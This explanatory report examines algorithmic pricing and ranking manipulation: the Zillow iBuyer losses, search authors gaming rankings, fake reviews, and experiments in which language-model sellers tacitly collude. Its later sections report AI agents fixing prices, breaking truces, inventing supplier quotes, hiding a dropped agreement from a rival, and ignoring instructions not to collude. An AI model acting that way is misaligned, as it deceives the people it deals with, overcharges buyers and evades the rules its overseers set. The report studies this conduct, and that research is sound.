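A stronger claim, that Zillow stopped its analysts from questioning or changing the algorithm's prices, is best treated as unconfirmed. If the overlays worked as the investors allege, Zillow paid more than its analysts had recommended, so their judgement did count for less. But people would then have overridden both the algorithm and the specialists who checked it, which would not show that the algorithm had escaped human control.

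No court has decided whether the allegations are true. In December 2022, the same court let most of the investors' claims proceed (*Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al*, 2022). In September 2025, an appeals court upheld their right to sue as a group, according to Bloomberg Law's *Zillow Investor Class Survives Appeal in Suit Over Home-Flipping* (2025). Zillow then petitioned the Supreme Court (Zillow, 2026).

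### Three explanations for the same losses

The losses could have come from bad forecasts, deliberately high offers, or adverse selection. A small example shows why purchase and resale prices alone may not reveal which.

In an example with one buyer and one owner, the owner knows that the house is worth $300,000 and would give up $9,000 for a quick sale, so any offer of at least $291,000 will succeed. The buyer's estimate is again off by up to $30,000 in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely. The buyer offers $30,000 less than its estimate, which is the most profitable discount in this example, ignoring other costs.

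| What changes | Share of offers accepted | Average profit per house |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% | $4,500 |
| Every estimate becomes $15,000 too high | 40% | −$3,000 |
| Managers add $15,000 to every offer | 40% | −$3,000 |
| Errors spread to $45,000 either way | 27% | −$3,000 |

Offers, purchases and losses are the same whether the forecast is $15,000 too high or a manager adds $15,000 to the offer. In the last row, the estimates are right on average and nobody has raised the offers, but the average loss is the same because the owner accepts more of the offers that contain the buyer's larger mistakes.

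Zillow blamed bad forecasting. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said the unpredictability of house prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". Fortune reports that by spring 2021 the market had overheated so much that the algorithm had difficulty making accurate predictions. The Journal adds that buyers had begun to value space and location in unusual ways during the pandemic, which a model trained on earlier sales would have trouble predicting. Most of the year's losses came in the second half, which is consistent with this explanation.

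Zillow bought many houses while its forecasts were getting worse, and forecasting error does not explain why. Buchak and colleagues report that other iBuyers seem to have cut their purchases in late 2021. Growth targets would explain why Zillow did not, and would also have made forecasting harder. Because Zillow was buying about three homes for each one it sold, many houses had to wait for renovation and resale, and the company had to predict prices further ahead. It also had fewer resales from which to learn that its recent offers were too high.

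The targets and the forecasts may not have been separate causes. If executives really believed the model was lagging behind a rising market, the overlays were a human forecast that prices would keep rising. Barton's statement and the investors' account could then both be partly right.

Conditions in 2021 also favoured adverse selection. In June, the typical listing found a buyer in under 30 days in about 67% of US metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year earlier. Buchak and colleagues argue that an iBuyer should have shrunk in such a market. Stanford GSB reports that Seru, a co-author, was not surprised by Zillow's failure. The team's first working paper came out almost a year before the closure, and their data end in 2018. However, they added their discussion of Zillow's exit in a July 2022 revision, when they already knew the outcome. They also decline to speculate about why Zillow expanded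 faster than its competitors.

Losses this large are hard to explain mainly by adverse selection. In the calibrated model, a hidden repair costs only $1,490. Even if every house Zillow bought in the third quarter had needed one, the repairs would account for less than 5% of the $31,000 write-down per home. Owners could have exploited much larger valuation errors in 2021 than in 2018, but the model does not estimate how large those errors were. The model is stronger as evidence that expanding was a bad idea than as an explanation for the size of the losses.

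An investigator could distinguish between these explanations better with Zillow's internal records. For each house, the investigator would need the algorithm's original price, the analysts' price, any overlay, the final offer and the owner's answer. Public records would show what the houses later sold for, including many whose owners had refused Zillow's offer. If the original prices were close to the later sale prices, the overlays were probably the cause. If the original prices were too high by the same amount for accepted and refused offers, the likely cause was a bad market forecast. If they were much further above the later sale prices for accepted offers than for refused ones, owners had been selectively accepting offers when the algorithm priced their houses too high.

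## Ranking items whose makers want to be ranked first

A homeowner can profit from an algorithm's valuation error without changing the house. Web page authors and product sellers can also change their items to suit the algorithm that ranks them. The ranking then affects which items exist, as well as which ones people see.

Most search systems follow the probability ranking principle, which Robertson formulated in 1977. They estimate the probability that each document is relevant to the query and list the documents from highest probability to lowest. For a fixed collection of documents, no other order serves users better, as long as all users value results the same way and one document's relevance doesn't depend on the others.

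Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, show that this can stop being true once authors respond to the ranking. They describe a web page that combines common information with some found nowhere else. If the page ranks low for popular queries, its author may delete the unique parts to make the popular parts stand out. People who want the unique information then can't find it anywhere.

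### A query with two meanings

Suppose many people search for "jaguar". 60% want the car (topic A) and 40% want the animal (topic B), but the search engine can't tell which a given user wants. Three equally skilled authors each write one page on one topic. Each author cares only about how often their page ranks first, and the search engine breaks ties at random.

A page about the car has a 60% chance of being relevant and a page about the animal has a 40% chance, so a fixed relevance ranking always puts a car page first. Because an author who writes about the animal never gets the top slot, all three authors write about the car, and each gets the top slot a third of the time.

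Now suppose the search engine gives the top slot to each available topic in proportion to demand. If one author switches to the animal, that author gets the top slot in 40% of searches instead of 33%, and the other two get 30% each. Neither of those two would gain by switching as well, because two animal pages would share the 40%.

| | Fixed relevance ranking | Ranking in proportion to demand |
|---|---|---|
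| Authors writing on A and on B | 3 and 0 | 2 and 1 |
| Users who find what they want in the top slot | 60% | 52% |
| Users who find what they want somewhere in the list | 60% | 100% |

The 52% is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4. Under the proportional ranking, fewer people find the right page in the top slot, but the other 48% now find it lower down. Users as a whole benefit if finding the right page lower down is worth more than a sixth as much to them as finding it at the top.

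The search engine can attract an author to topic B with less randomness than this. When everyone writes about the car, each author gets a third of the top slots, so a larger share for topic B is enough. With ten authors, that share only has to exceed a tenth, and top-slot relevance stays at about 58%.

Engineers who relied on tests with saved data would draw the wrong conclusion here. Once the animal page exists, switching back to the fixed ranking seems to improve results, because 60% of users find what they want in the top slot and the rest find it lower down. The improvement lasts only until the animal page's author notices that the page never ranks first and rewrites it.

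### When relevance ranking works and when it fails

The failure in this example comes from the ambiguous query. Ben Basat and colleagues model every query as being about one known topic, so an author who switched to writing about the animal would rank first for every query about the animal. They also count only the top result and assume that an author benefits exactly as much as users do.

Relevance ranking works well, but not perfectly, in this model when two equally skilled authors each write on one topic. Suppose two-thirds of queries are about topic A and one-third about topic B. If both authors write on A, each comes first for a third of all queries. Switching to B would also give an author a third, so neither has a reason to switch, and a third of users find nothing. The best outcome, with one author on each topic, would serve 1.5 times as many people. Ben Basat and colleagues prove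 that in such markets the best outcome never serves more than 1.5 times as many people as relevance ranking does, and that no other ranking rule can guarantee a smaller gap.

Ranking by relevance serves users less well when authors differ in skill. Suppose the first author's page would be worth 10 to users on topic A or 9 on topic B, while the second author's would be worth 9 on A or 1 on B. These values already reflect how many users want each topic. The first author writes on A and ranks first. The second author can't outrank that page, so they write on B, and users get a total value of 11. If the authors swapped topics, users would get 18.

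Ben Basat and colleagues propose tossing a coin whenever two pages on the same topic are close in quality. If both authors in the example write on A, the first now earns only 5 on average, and so prefers to write on B and earn 9. The second writes on A, and users get the full 18. The search engine never has to toss the coin, because the authors no longer write on the same topic.

In the worst case, relevance ranking gives users about half of the best possible total. With two authors, the coin-toss rule guarantees at least 59% of that total. No rule that judges authors only on the pages they actually wrote can guarantee more than two-thirds.

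Relevance ranking can also discourage pages that cover two topics. Such a page always ranks below one that is entirely about the query's topic, even if users would find it almost as useful. Ben Basat and colleagues show that occasionally putting the two-topic page first can give authors enough reason to write it.

None of the authors in these examples writes spam, so removing every deceptive page would not bring back the missing page about the animal. Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022) point out more generally in *Competitive Search* that authors' incentives have consequences well beyond the need to fight spam.

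### How authors learn what the ranking rewards

Authors rarely know the ranking formula, but they can see which pages come first. In *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017) studied how authors use this information by running an eight-round competition among 52 students, covering 31 queries. Each student competed on three queries, usually against four others, and earned course credit for ranking high.

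For each query, the students started from the same relevant sample document and wrote plain text of up to 150 words. From the second round on, they saw the previous round's documents in ranked order. The hidden ranking formula combined each document's match to the query with measures of its quality, and favored documents that differed from the sample. Exact copies of another student's document ranked last, and documents that people judged to be stuffed with keywords were ranked lower.

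The main strategy was to imitate the winning documents. Raifer and colleagues looked at documents that had lost at least four rounds in a row before winning. On measures such as the use of query words, these documents became more like the winners, whether they had started above or below them. Over the rounds, documents tended to include more of the query's words and to use a less varied vocabulary.

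This made the next winner fairly predictable. Raifer and colleagues trained a program to predict the winner from how each document had changed and how closely it resembled the last winner, without giving the program the ranking formula. In rounds where a new author took first place, the program picked the right winner about three-quarters of the time, compared with about a quarter for a random guess. Its reported accuracy in labelling documents as winners or losers was 87.8%, but labelling every document a loser would score 75.3%.

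Imitation also makes sense in theory. Suppose authors believe that one number of query words is best, and that a page ranks lower the further it is from that number. An author who uses the words three times and loses to one who uses them six times can rule out three or fewer. The best number might be four, six or nine. Moving up towards six keeps the page in the possible range, while going past six takes more rewriting with no known benefit.

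Raifer and colleagues prove that it is stable for losers to move towards the winner while the winner changes nothing. Their proof assumes that the documents' authors want to limit the most they could lose by not knowing the ranking formula. The formula in the competition did not have a single best value for each measure, but the students behaved roughly as if it did.

When authors imitate each other, users get less variety and the original page can lose its position. In a classroom competition over short texts, most students held first place for no more than three rounds in a row. But the competition left out much of what matters on the web, including links, clicks and the consequences of misrepresenting a real business.

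Imitation is harder when a page has to rank well for several queries at once. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) proves that there may then be no stable outcome, so authors could keep rewriting their pages indefinitely. In its experiments, authors found it harder to improve their rank for several queries when a neural network ranked the pages than when a conventional formula did. Makers have the same reason to adapt when a language model ranks their items.

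### Manufactured signals

Search engines and marketplaces also use evidence that normally comes from other people, such as links, clicks, purchases and reviews. Makers can manufacture this evidence without changing their items.

A search engine may treat a link as a recommendation from another site, so a site's owner can set up several other sites that link to it. If clicks count towards the ranking, people or software can search for a query and repeatedly click the same result. A seller can inflate its sales by privately refunding customers, and can pay for favourable reviews. In each case, the system records the activity correctly, but the activity is misleading evidence of what people prefer.

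A temporary fake signal can have a lasting effect if a high rank itself produces more genuine evidence. Suppose two products are equally good, and a marketplace ranks them by the previous week's sales. The product in first place sells 210 units a week and the other sells 140. One week, the seller in second place arranges 71 fake purchases, so its total rises to 211 and it moves into first place. The next week it sells 210 genuine units while its rival sells 140, so it stays first without more fake purchases.

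If each fake purchase costs the seller $5 and each extra sale earns it $2, the scheme costs $355 and brings in $140 a week, so it pays for itself in the third week. The honest rival permanently loses a third of its sales. By the third week, the latest sales records are all genuine, so a spam team that checks only recent orders will find nothing wrong.

The marketplace could limit the damage by comparing each product's sales with the sales normally expected at its position. Both products would then score the same in the second week, so the fake purchases would give no lasting advantage.

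### Bought reviews on Amazon

Bought reviews can increase sales by persuading the shoppers who read them and by bringing a product to more shoppers' attention. Proserpio, Hollenbeck and He (2021) point out in *How Fake Customer Reviews Do — and Don’t — Work* that platforms such as Amazon use product ratings in their search rankings.

Researchers usually have to guess which reviews are fake, but He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) directly observed Amazon sellers seeking them. The sellers posted in private online groups to find customers who would buy a product and leave a positive review in exchange for compensation. Research assistants joined the groups and recorded which products the sellers were buying reviews for and for how long. The team then tracked those products' reviews, ratings, prices and sales ranks on Amazon.

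*The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022) found that sellers bought reviews for many kinds of product, including some that already had high ratings and many reviews. After sellers bought reviews, a product's average rating and number of reviews rose significantly, but only for a short time.

A seller might also have cut its price or advertised more during the same period, so a rise in sales would not prove that the reviews caused it. The researchers therefore used a sharp, temporary change in Amazon's policy that affected ratings for reasons unrelated to any one seller's plans. They concluded that manipulating ratings has a large causal effect on sales.

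After sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for newer products. This suggests that the purchased reviews mostly promoted low-quality products rather than helping good new ones become known. They harmed customers who trusted the ratings and honest sellers who lost sales to these products. Amazon deleted many reviews, but this did not prevent the short-term rise in ratings.

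The effect is short-lived, unlike the permanent gain in the fake-purchase example. One reason may be that disappointed customers can leave bad reviews, while a list of past sales does not include complaints.

### Giving more exposure to sellers who cut prices

A marketplace can also choose a ranking rule that makes sellers respond in ways that help customers. Johnson and colleagues, whose experiments with Q-learning sellers came up earlier, compared two such rules. The simple rule shows customers only the cheapest sellers. The history-based rule also uses past prices. It gives the slot to the cheapest seller, which keeps it until it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin.

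If sellers compete normally, the simple rule pushes prices down to cost. In Johnson and colleagues' model, customers benefit even if the marketplace hides up to about 63% of the products. The rule can fail if sellers are patient, meaning that they value future profits almost as much as today's. Sellers whose pricing algorithms update every few minutes are effectively very patient, because the next period comes so soon.

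Patience matters in the two-seller market used earlier to illustrate price cycles, which has no costs and a monopoly price of 10 that earns 100 per period. If both sellers charge 10 and the marketplace shows customers one of them at random, each earns 50 on average. A seller that cuts its price to 9.99 earns about 100 once. If its rival then starts a price war, the seller that cut its price earns almost nothing afterwards, so a patient seller prefers to keep charging 10 and sharing the market.

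Under the history-based rule with a margin of 3, a seller can cut its price to 9.99, win the slot and then drop its price to 3. A rival would have to charge less than zero to take the slot back. Customers buy 20 minus the price, so the seller earns 3 × 17 = 51 in every later period, compared with 50 from sharing the slot. Both sellers can make this calculation, so sharing breaks down and, in theory, prices fall to cost. A margin of 2 would not be enough to end the sharing, because the seller would have to drop its price to 2 and would earn only 36 per period.

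Johnson and colleagues tested both rules on pairs of patient Q-learning sellers. The table compares results from their 2020 working paper with a marketplace that shows every customer both products. Consumer surplus is what purchases are worth to customers beyond what they pay. The simple rule applied to all customers, and the history-based rule applied to whichever share of them worked best, either 96% or 99%.

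| | Products differ noticeably | Products are close substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, change in price | −7% | −8% |
| Simple rule, change in consumer surplus | −7% | +35% |
| History-based rule, change in price | −18% | −15% |
| History-based rule, change in consumer surplus | +25% | +75% |

The simple rule hurt customers when products differed noticeably, because the lower price didn't make up for the loss of choice. It helped when products were close substitutes, although the theory for fully colluding sellers predicted that it would not. Johnson and colleagues also varied how the algorithms learned, using three sellers and noticeably different products. In these tests, the simple rule never helped customers, while the history-based rule helped them in 97.8% of the settings.

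The history-based rule worked much less well when it applied to every customer. The seller without the slot then sold nothing across a wide range of prices, so its algorithm could not learn that a large enough price cut would win the slot. An algorithm that kept track of which seller held the advantage avoided this problem. Using one raised the best gain in consumer surplus from 25% to 50% in the market with noticeably different products. A marketplace that adopts such a rule therefore has a good reason to tell sellers how the rule works.

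In the published version, from 2023, Johnson and colleagues likewise conclude that platforms may need "nonneutral" rules, meaning rules that treat sellers differently according to their past behaviour. Such rules can be unfair to an honest newcomer. A seller that is cheaper by less than the margin stays hidden, even though customers would pay less if they could see it.

*Supplement to "Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms"* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) analyses a version that occasionally removes the advantage at random, so that all sellers compete equally for the slot. In theory, prices still fall to cost if the margin is large enough and the advantage usually lasts.

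A marketplace may also be reluctant to lower prices if it takes a percentage of sales. In the working paper's two-seller simulations with noticeably different products, the history-based rule would maintain total revenue only if each 1% gain in consumer surplus attracted about 2% more shoppers. With close substitutes, about 0.3% would be enough. (For these estimates, the rule applied to 70% of customers.)

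### When algorithms learn to bid less for advertising

Many marketplaces sell some of their top positions in advertising auctions. Sellers then choose a bid as well as a price, which can reverse the usual effect of coordination on customers.

Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, simulated Q-learning sellers that set both prices and advertising bids. Some customers in their model look only at the first results because searching further takes too much effort. When this effort is high, the sponsored position is valuable, so competing sellers bid a lot for it and raise their prices to cover part of the cost. The learning algorithms instead settled on lower bids, and their prices ended up below the competitive level.

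Adding an advertising cost to the two-seller example shows how this can happen. Suppose each seller pays 1 per unit sold, a simplification because real advertisers usually pay per click. The Nash price is then (2.5 + 1)/1.6, or about 2.19. If the sellers stopped bidding against each other and advertising cost them nothing, even the joint-monopoly price would be lower, at 2.08, and each seller's profit would rise from 1.41 to 2.60.

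The result depends on how expensive the advertising was. If it had cost 0.50 per unit, the Nash price would have been 1.88, so customers would have been worse off paying 2.08. The two prices are equal when advertising costs about 0.83 per unit. Below that cost, the harm from coordinating on prices outweighs the benefit from coordinating on bids.

Zhao and Berman also looked for this pattern in Amazon data covering more than 2,000 search keywords and about two million products. They estimated how hard it was for customers to search, and inferred the use of pricing algorithms from how sellers' prices moved together. Prices were lower where both measures were high, as their model predicts. The evidence is indirect because prices can also move together for other reasons.

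The platform loses advertising revenue when sellers bid less, but it earns more commission if lower prices increase sales. In the simulations, the extra commission outweighed the lost advertising revenue when customers found it hard to search. The platform could increase its profit further by raising the commission rate, which still left sellers and customers better off than under ordinary competition. Raising the minimum bid did not increase profit, because the algorithms then coordinated on even lower bids.

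## Language models as sellers, shoppers and rankers

The learning programs described so far start with no information about trade and learn to set prices from profits alone. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, has already been trained on an enormous amount of text, including accounts of price wars, cartels and sales tricks. It takes instructions in ordinary language and can write a plan before it sets a price. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) adds that such a model needs no costly training for each new market. It could have far more strategic awareness than a repricer, but only if what it writes about its rivals affects what it does.

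Suppose a rival resets its price upward at night and a language model raises its own price to match. The model's plan might attribute the rival's higher price to stronger demand, in which case the model has missed the tactic. The plan might instead describe the reset correctly, in which case the model has detected the tactic but not countered it. Or the plan might include the reasoning that both sellers will earn more at the higher price, in which case the model is cooperating with the rival at the buyer's expense.

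Customers pay the same in each case, but the remedies differ. If a system misses a tactic, better information can help it detect the tactic. If it detects the tactic but doesn't respond, it needs a rule or a person to turn the observation into a decision. Better understanding doesn't stop cooperation and may make it worse, because the seller profits from it.

### Two copies of GPT-4

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran two copies of GPT-4 against each other for 300 rounds. In each round, each copy received up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own sales and profits, along with notes it had written the round before. The copies could not exchange messages. The researchers instructed them to seek the highest long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

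Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that the model should not undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky experiments and included the reminder that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

Each unit cost the seller 1.00. The Nash price was 1.47 and the joint-monopoly price was 1.92. With the reminder about undercutting, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69, about halfway between the two. With the profit wording, prices were higher, sometimes above 1.92, and profits were close to the monopoly level. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a lower price would typically sell more, it answered yes in 20 out of 20 tries under either wording, so the reminder added no new information.

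In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using only the profit wording. The average price was 1.79, or 22% above the Nash price. Average profit was 27.2, compared with 22.3 at the Nash price and 33.8 at the joint-monopoly price. GPT-5.2 therefore still overcharged customers, but it captured less than half of the possible gain in profit, while GPT-4 had captured nearly all of it with the same wording. A follow-up paper by the same team found the tendency to overcharge, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models too.

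### Do the written plans matter?

A model's stated reasons may not have produced its price. Fish and colleagues tested this by rewinding their GPT-4 runs to an early round, replacing the model's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and asking for a new price. Across 3,024 such trials, prices rose by an average of 0.039. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. The researchers also erased the model's other notes, which could have affected prices by itself. But that would not explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects.

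These changes are small compared with the monopoly markup of 0.92, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned a price war. Concern about price wars is therefore probably not the only cause of the high prices.

Fish and colleagues also argue that the models rewarded high prices and punished low ones. Under the profit wording, a seller's price moved by about 0.10 for each 1.00 change in its rival's previous price, compared with 0.02 under the undercutting wording. This is weaker evidence, because a seller can follow its rival's price without trying to reward or punish it. In the two-seller example used throughout, a seller that simply best-responds moves its price by 0.20 for each 1.00 change in its rival's.

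Managers can't easily correct the behaviour by rewording the instructions. In theory, sellers that care less about future profits have more reason to undercut. But when Fish and colleagues told the model that earlier profit was always preferable to later profit, the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, although the model's plans became 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. Asking the model about collusion doesn't help much either. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered no.

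The prompt's wording also mattered when GPT-4 was the buyer. Two copies bid against each other in repeated auctions where, in theory, each should bid the item's full value. When reminded that lower bids mean higher profits, they bid well below that value at the auctioneer's expense. Each earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per auction, compared with 0.6% when reminded that higher bids win more often.

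### Four companies' models in one market

Competing shops may use models from different companies. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested four: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each was its company's cheapest model, with reasoning set to the minimum. In each run, four sellers set prices for 200 rounds without communicating, and Lee ran each combination of models 20 times. The Nash price was 1.33 and the joint-monopoly price was 2.05.

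In the table, 0% of the monopoly gain means sellers earned their Nash profit, and 100% means they earned as much as a joint monopoly would. The figures cover the last 50 rounds.

| Models running the four sellers | Average price | Share of monopoly gain | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
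| GPT only | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 |

The GPT sellers earned low profits because their prices were too high, not because they competed. In 14 of their 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, so high that many customers bought nothing, which hurt both sellers and customers. The sellers' plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near rivals' prices, so they barely considered what those rivals wanted. Two GPT sellers were also enough to keep most mixed markets from settling.

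Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run, compared with 2.50 for Claude. Both cut their prices for about 30 rounds and then almost stopped cutting. Because Gemini started higher, markets with two Gemini sellers tended to settle at higher prices.

When DeepSeek shared a market with Gemini, its sellers charged 1.79 on average, while Gemini's charged 1.85. Charging six cents less gave the DeepSeek sellers 87% of the monopoly gain, compared with 59% for the Gemini sellers. Across all the pairings, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Lee reports the same order when one seller used each model, except that Claude was slightly ahead of DeepSeek, at 16% to 12%.

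Fish and colleagues saw something similar when they gave two copies of GPT-4 differently worded prompts. The copy reminded about undercutting charged less than its rival and earned more. A regulator who looks for the seller that raised prices may therefore find the one that gained least.

Every seller received all four prices, so the leaders had the data to detect undercutting. But after round 30, a Gemini seller that had just been undercut lowered its own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and a Claude seller only 18%. The sellers also passed up profits. If all four charge the joint-monopoly price and one cuts to 1.50, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 per round until the others respond. A cut that deep might have provoked a stronger reaction than the ones Lee recorded, but the high prices seem to have relied at least partly on inertia.

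Some of the notes read more like cooperation. Words such as "collude" or "collusion" appeared in the notes for 34% of DeepSeek's decisions, 23% of Gemini's, 21% of Claude's and 0.1% of GPT's, although Lee's instructions never mentioned coordination. In four of the Gemini-only runs, all the sellers stayed at 3.00 and described this as a stable cooperative outcome. Each earned less than half its Nash profit, so this cooperation hurt the sellers as well as the buyer.

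Lee used one set of instructions, and the strongest models may behave differently. The evidence that particular pairings raise or lower prices is also tentative, because none of those effects remained statistically significant after Lee corrected for multiple comparisons.

### Telling the models not to collude

Sellers can also cooperate by dividing a market between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of two goods to supply. Each firm could make one good more cheaply than its rival, and the firms ended up splitting the market without communicating. According to Lee, the models were GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, and each firm withdrew from the good that its rival made more cheaply.

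Lee also summarises a 2026 follow-up by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues that used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Instructing the models not to collude did not reduce collusion, but an enforcement system outside the models did. This fits the idea that the collusion is not caused by a failure to understand. Even a model that can identify collusion well enough to obey a ban may still collude because its main instruction is to make money.

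### A shop that customers talked into losses

Language models have also run real shops, where the people trying to influence them were mostly customers. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they named Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. Under its instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, Claudius had to generate profits and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes and chat with customers.

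Employees persuaded Claudius to give discounts and to sell tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. This harmed the shop and benefited its customers. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic added a supervising agent, Seymour Cash, that ran on the same model as Claudius. Seymour Cash set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved.

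But the supervisor approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the whole price of an item instead of part of it. The supervisor had stated the problem in a message banning prices with a margin under 50%, but it didn't act on it. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made them run the business like a friend who wants to be nice.

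Fixed procedures worked better. Anthropic prompted Claudius to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them. Other changes let it see what each item had cost and collect payment before ordering. A person still had to make the purchases. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. It is hard to know what caused the improvement, because Anthropic made several changes at once and employees were also getting tired of haggling.

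Claudius still failed to spot some simple tricks. When an employee claimed that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the supervisor, Claudius accepted this without evidence. After a further suggestion, it announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive, and the people running the project had to intervene.

Another employee proposed fixing a price for onions to be delivered in January. The supervisor drafted a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, under which the shop would pay the difference if the market price rose. If the price had risen to $1.00 a pound, the shop would have owed $140. Neither agent questioned the deal until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

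Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system in their newsroom, and the reporters also found ways to get free goods. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counted seven real vending machines controlled by language models, all in the offices of AI companies or related firms.

### Vending machines in competition

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine for a simulated year and deals with suppliers who may try to exploit it. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives the average balance over five runs. A version called the Arena puts several models' machines in the same location. According to the instructions quoted in *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on an Anthropic safety report, all but the most profitable agents will be shut down after a year.

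In the latest round, from July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed on a simulated San Francisco street and could email each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others agreed.

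Suppose 300 customers always choose the cheapest machine and split evenly when prices are equal. At $2.15, each seller makes $65. If one cuts its price to $2.14, it makes $192, and each customer saves one cent. A broken price agreement therefore doesn't necessarily restore competition, at least not right away.

Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It also invented competing quotes when negotiating with suppliers. It had identified its rivals' interests, and at one point it wrote that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. It still cooperated with its rivals, later proposing price floors and ways to divide up products.

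TechFeed reports that Opus 5 dropped one agreement with Kimi K3 and kept quiet about it for a week while both rivals undercut Kimi K3. Opus 5 also offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

Earlier rounds don't show steady progress in either direction:

- In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. In the solo test, it had turned $500 into an average of about $8,000.
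- In April, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 without lying to suppliers or denying refunds, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). The claim came from Sam Altman, who runs the company that makes GPT-5.5, though he was citing Andon Labs.
- In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported fewer cartels and no deception, but also lower earnings.
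- In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

Honesty may not fully explain Opus 4.8's lower earnings. Andon Labs' co-founder, in a post that Backlist reproduces, attributed part of the decline to the model's weakness against adversarial agents. GPT-5.5's win also suggests that a model can do well without deception.

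The threat of a shutdown may encourage ruthless behaviour that an ordinary shop's instructions would not. Models might also act differently if they can tell that a market is simulated. TechFeed notes that Anthropic reported an unusually low rate of deception for Opus 5 five days before Andon Labs published its results. Anthropic's audits and the Arena tested the model in different situations, so both findings could be accurate.

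### Agents that shop

A language model can also choose products for a customer. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah and colleagues (2025) tested such agents in a mock shop. They shuffled the order of the products, added labels for sponsorship, endorsement or scarcity, and changed prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. Because they assigned these changes at random, they could measure how each one affected the agent's choice.

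A product's position on the page had a very large effect on whether the agent chose it, even when nothing else changed. Different models favoured different positions, so a seller would need to know which model its customers use. Telling the agent to ignore position did not significantly reduce the effect. Because the agent had been warned, this failure is more like noticing a problem and not acting on it than like failing to spot a tactic.

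*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) builds this bias into a simulation rather than testing live agents again. Each product gets a score of 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price, plus bonuses for features that bias the agent. The best position adds 1.30, while realistic differences in quality and price change the score by only about 0.15. The agent then picks each product with a probability proportional to e raised to its score.

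Suppose there are two products and the worse one is in the best position. The position bonus adds 1.30 to its score, which outweighs its 0.15 disadvantage and puts it ahead by 1.15, so the agent picks it about 76% of the time. Without the bonus, the agent would pick it about 46% of the time. The shopper gets worse value, and the maker of the better product loses sales.

Randomly shuffling the two products would stop either seller from benefiting from its position, but it would protect honest sellers much more than it would protect shoppers. Position would still decide most individual choices, so the agent would choose the better product only about 53% of the time.

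Real purchases also involve finding sellers and negotiating with them. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source simulation in which language models represent synthetic customers and businesses from the first search to payment. It measures how much buyers and sellers gain from trading this way, and how vulnerable the agents are to manipulation and bias. Researchers can also use it to test for tactics that a single page of products can't include, such as misleading claims during a negotiation.

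### Product text written for the model

A language model that ranks or recommends products reads their descriptions, so a seller can try to raise a product's position by rewriting its description. The human authors in earlier ranking competitions did this by imitating the winners. A seller can now use another language model to do the rewriting, which can quickly produce and compare many versions.

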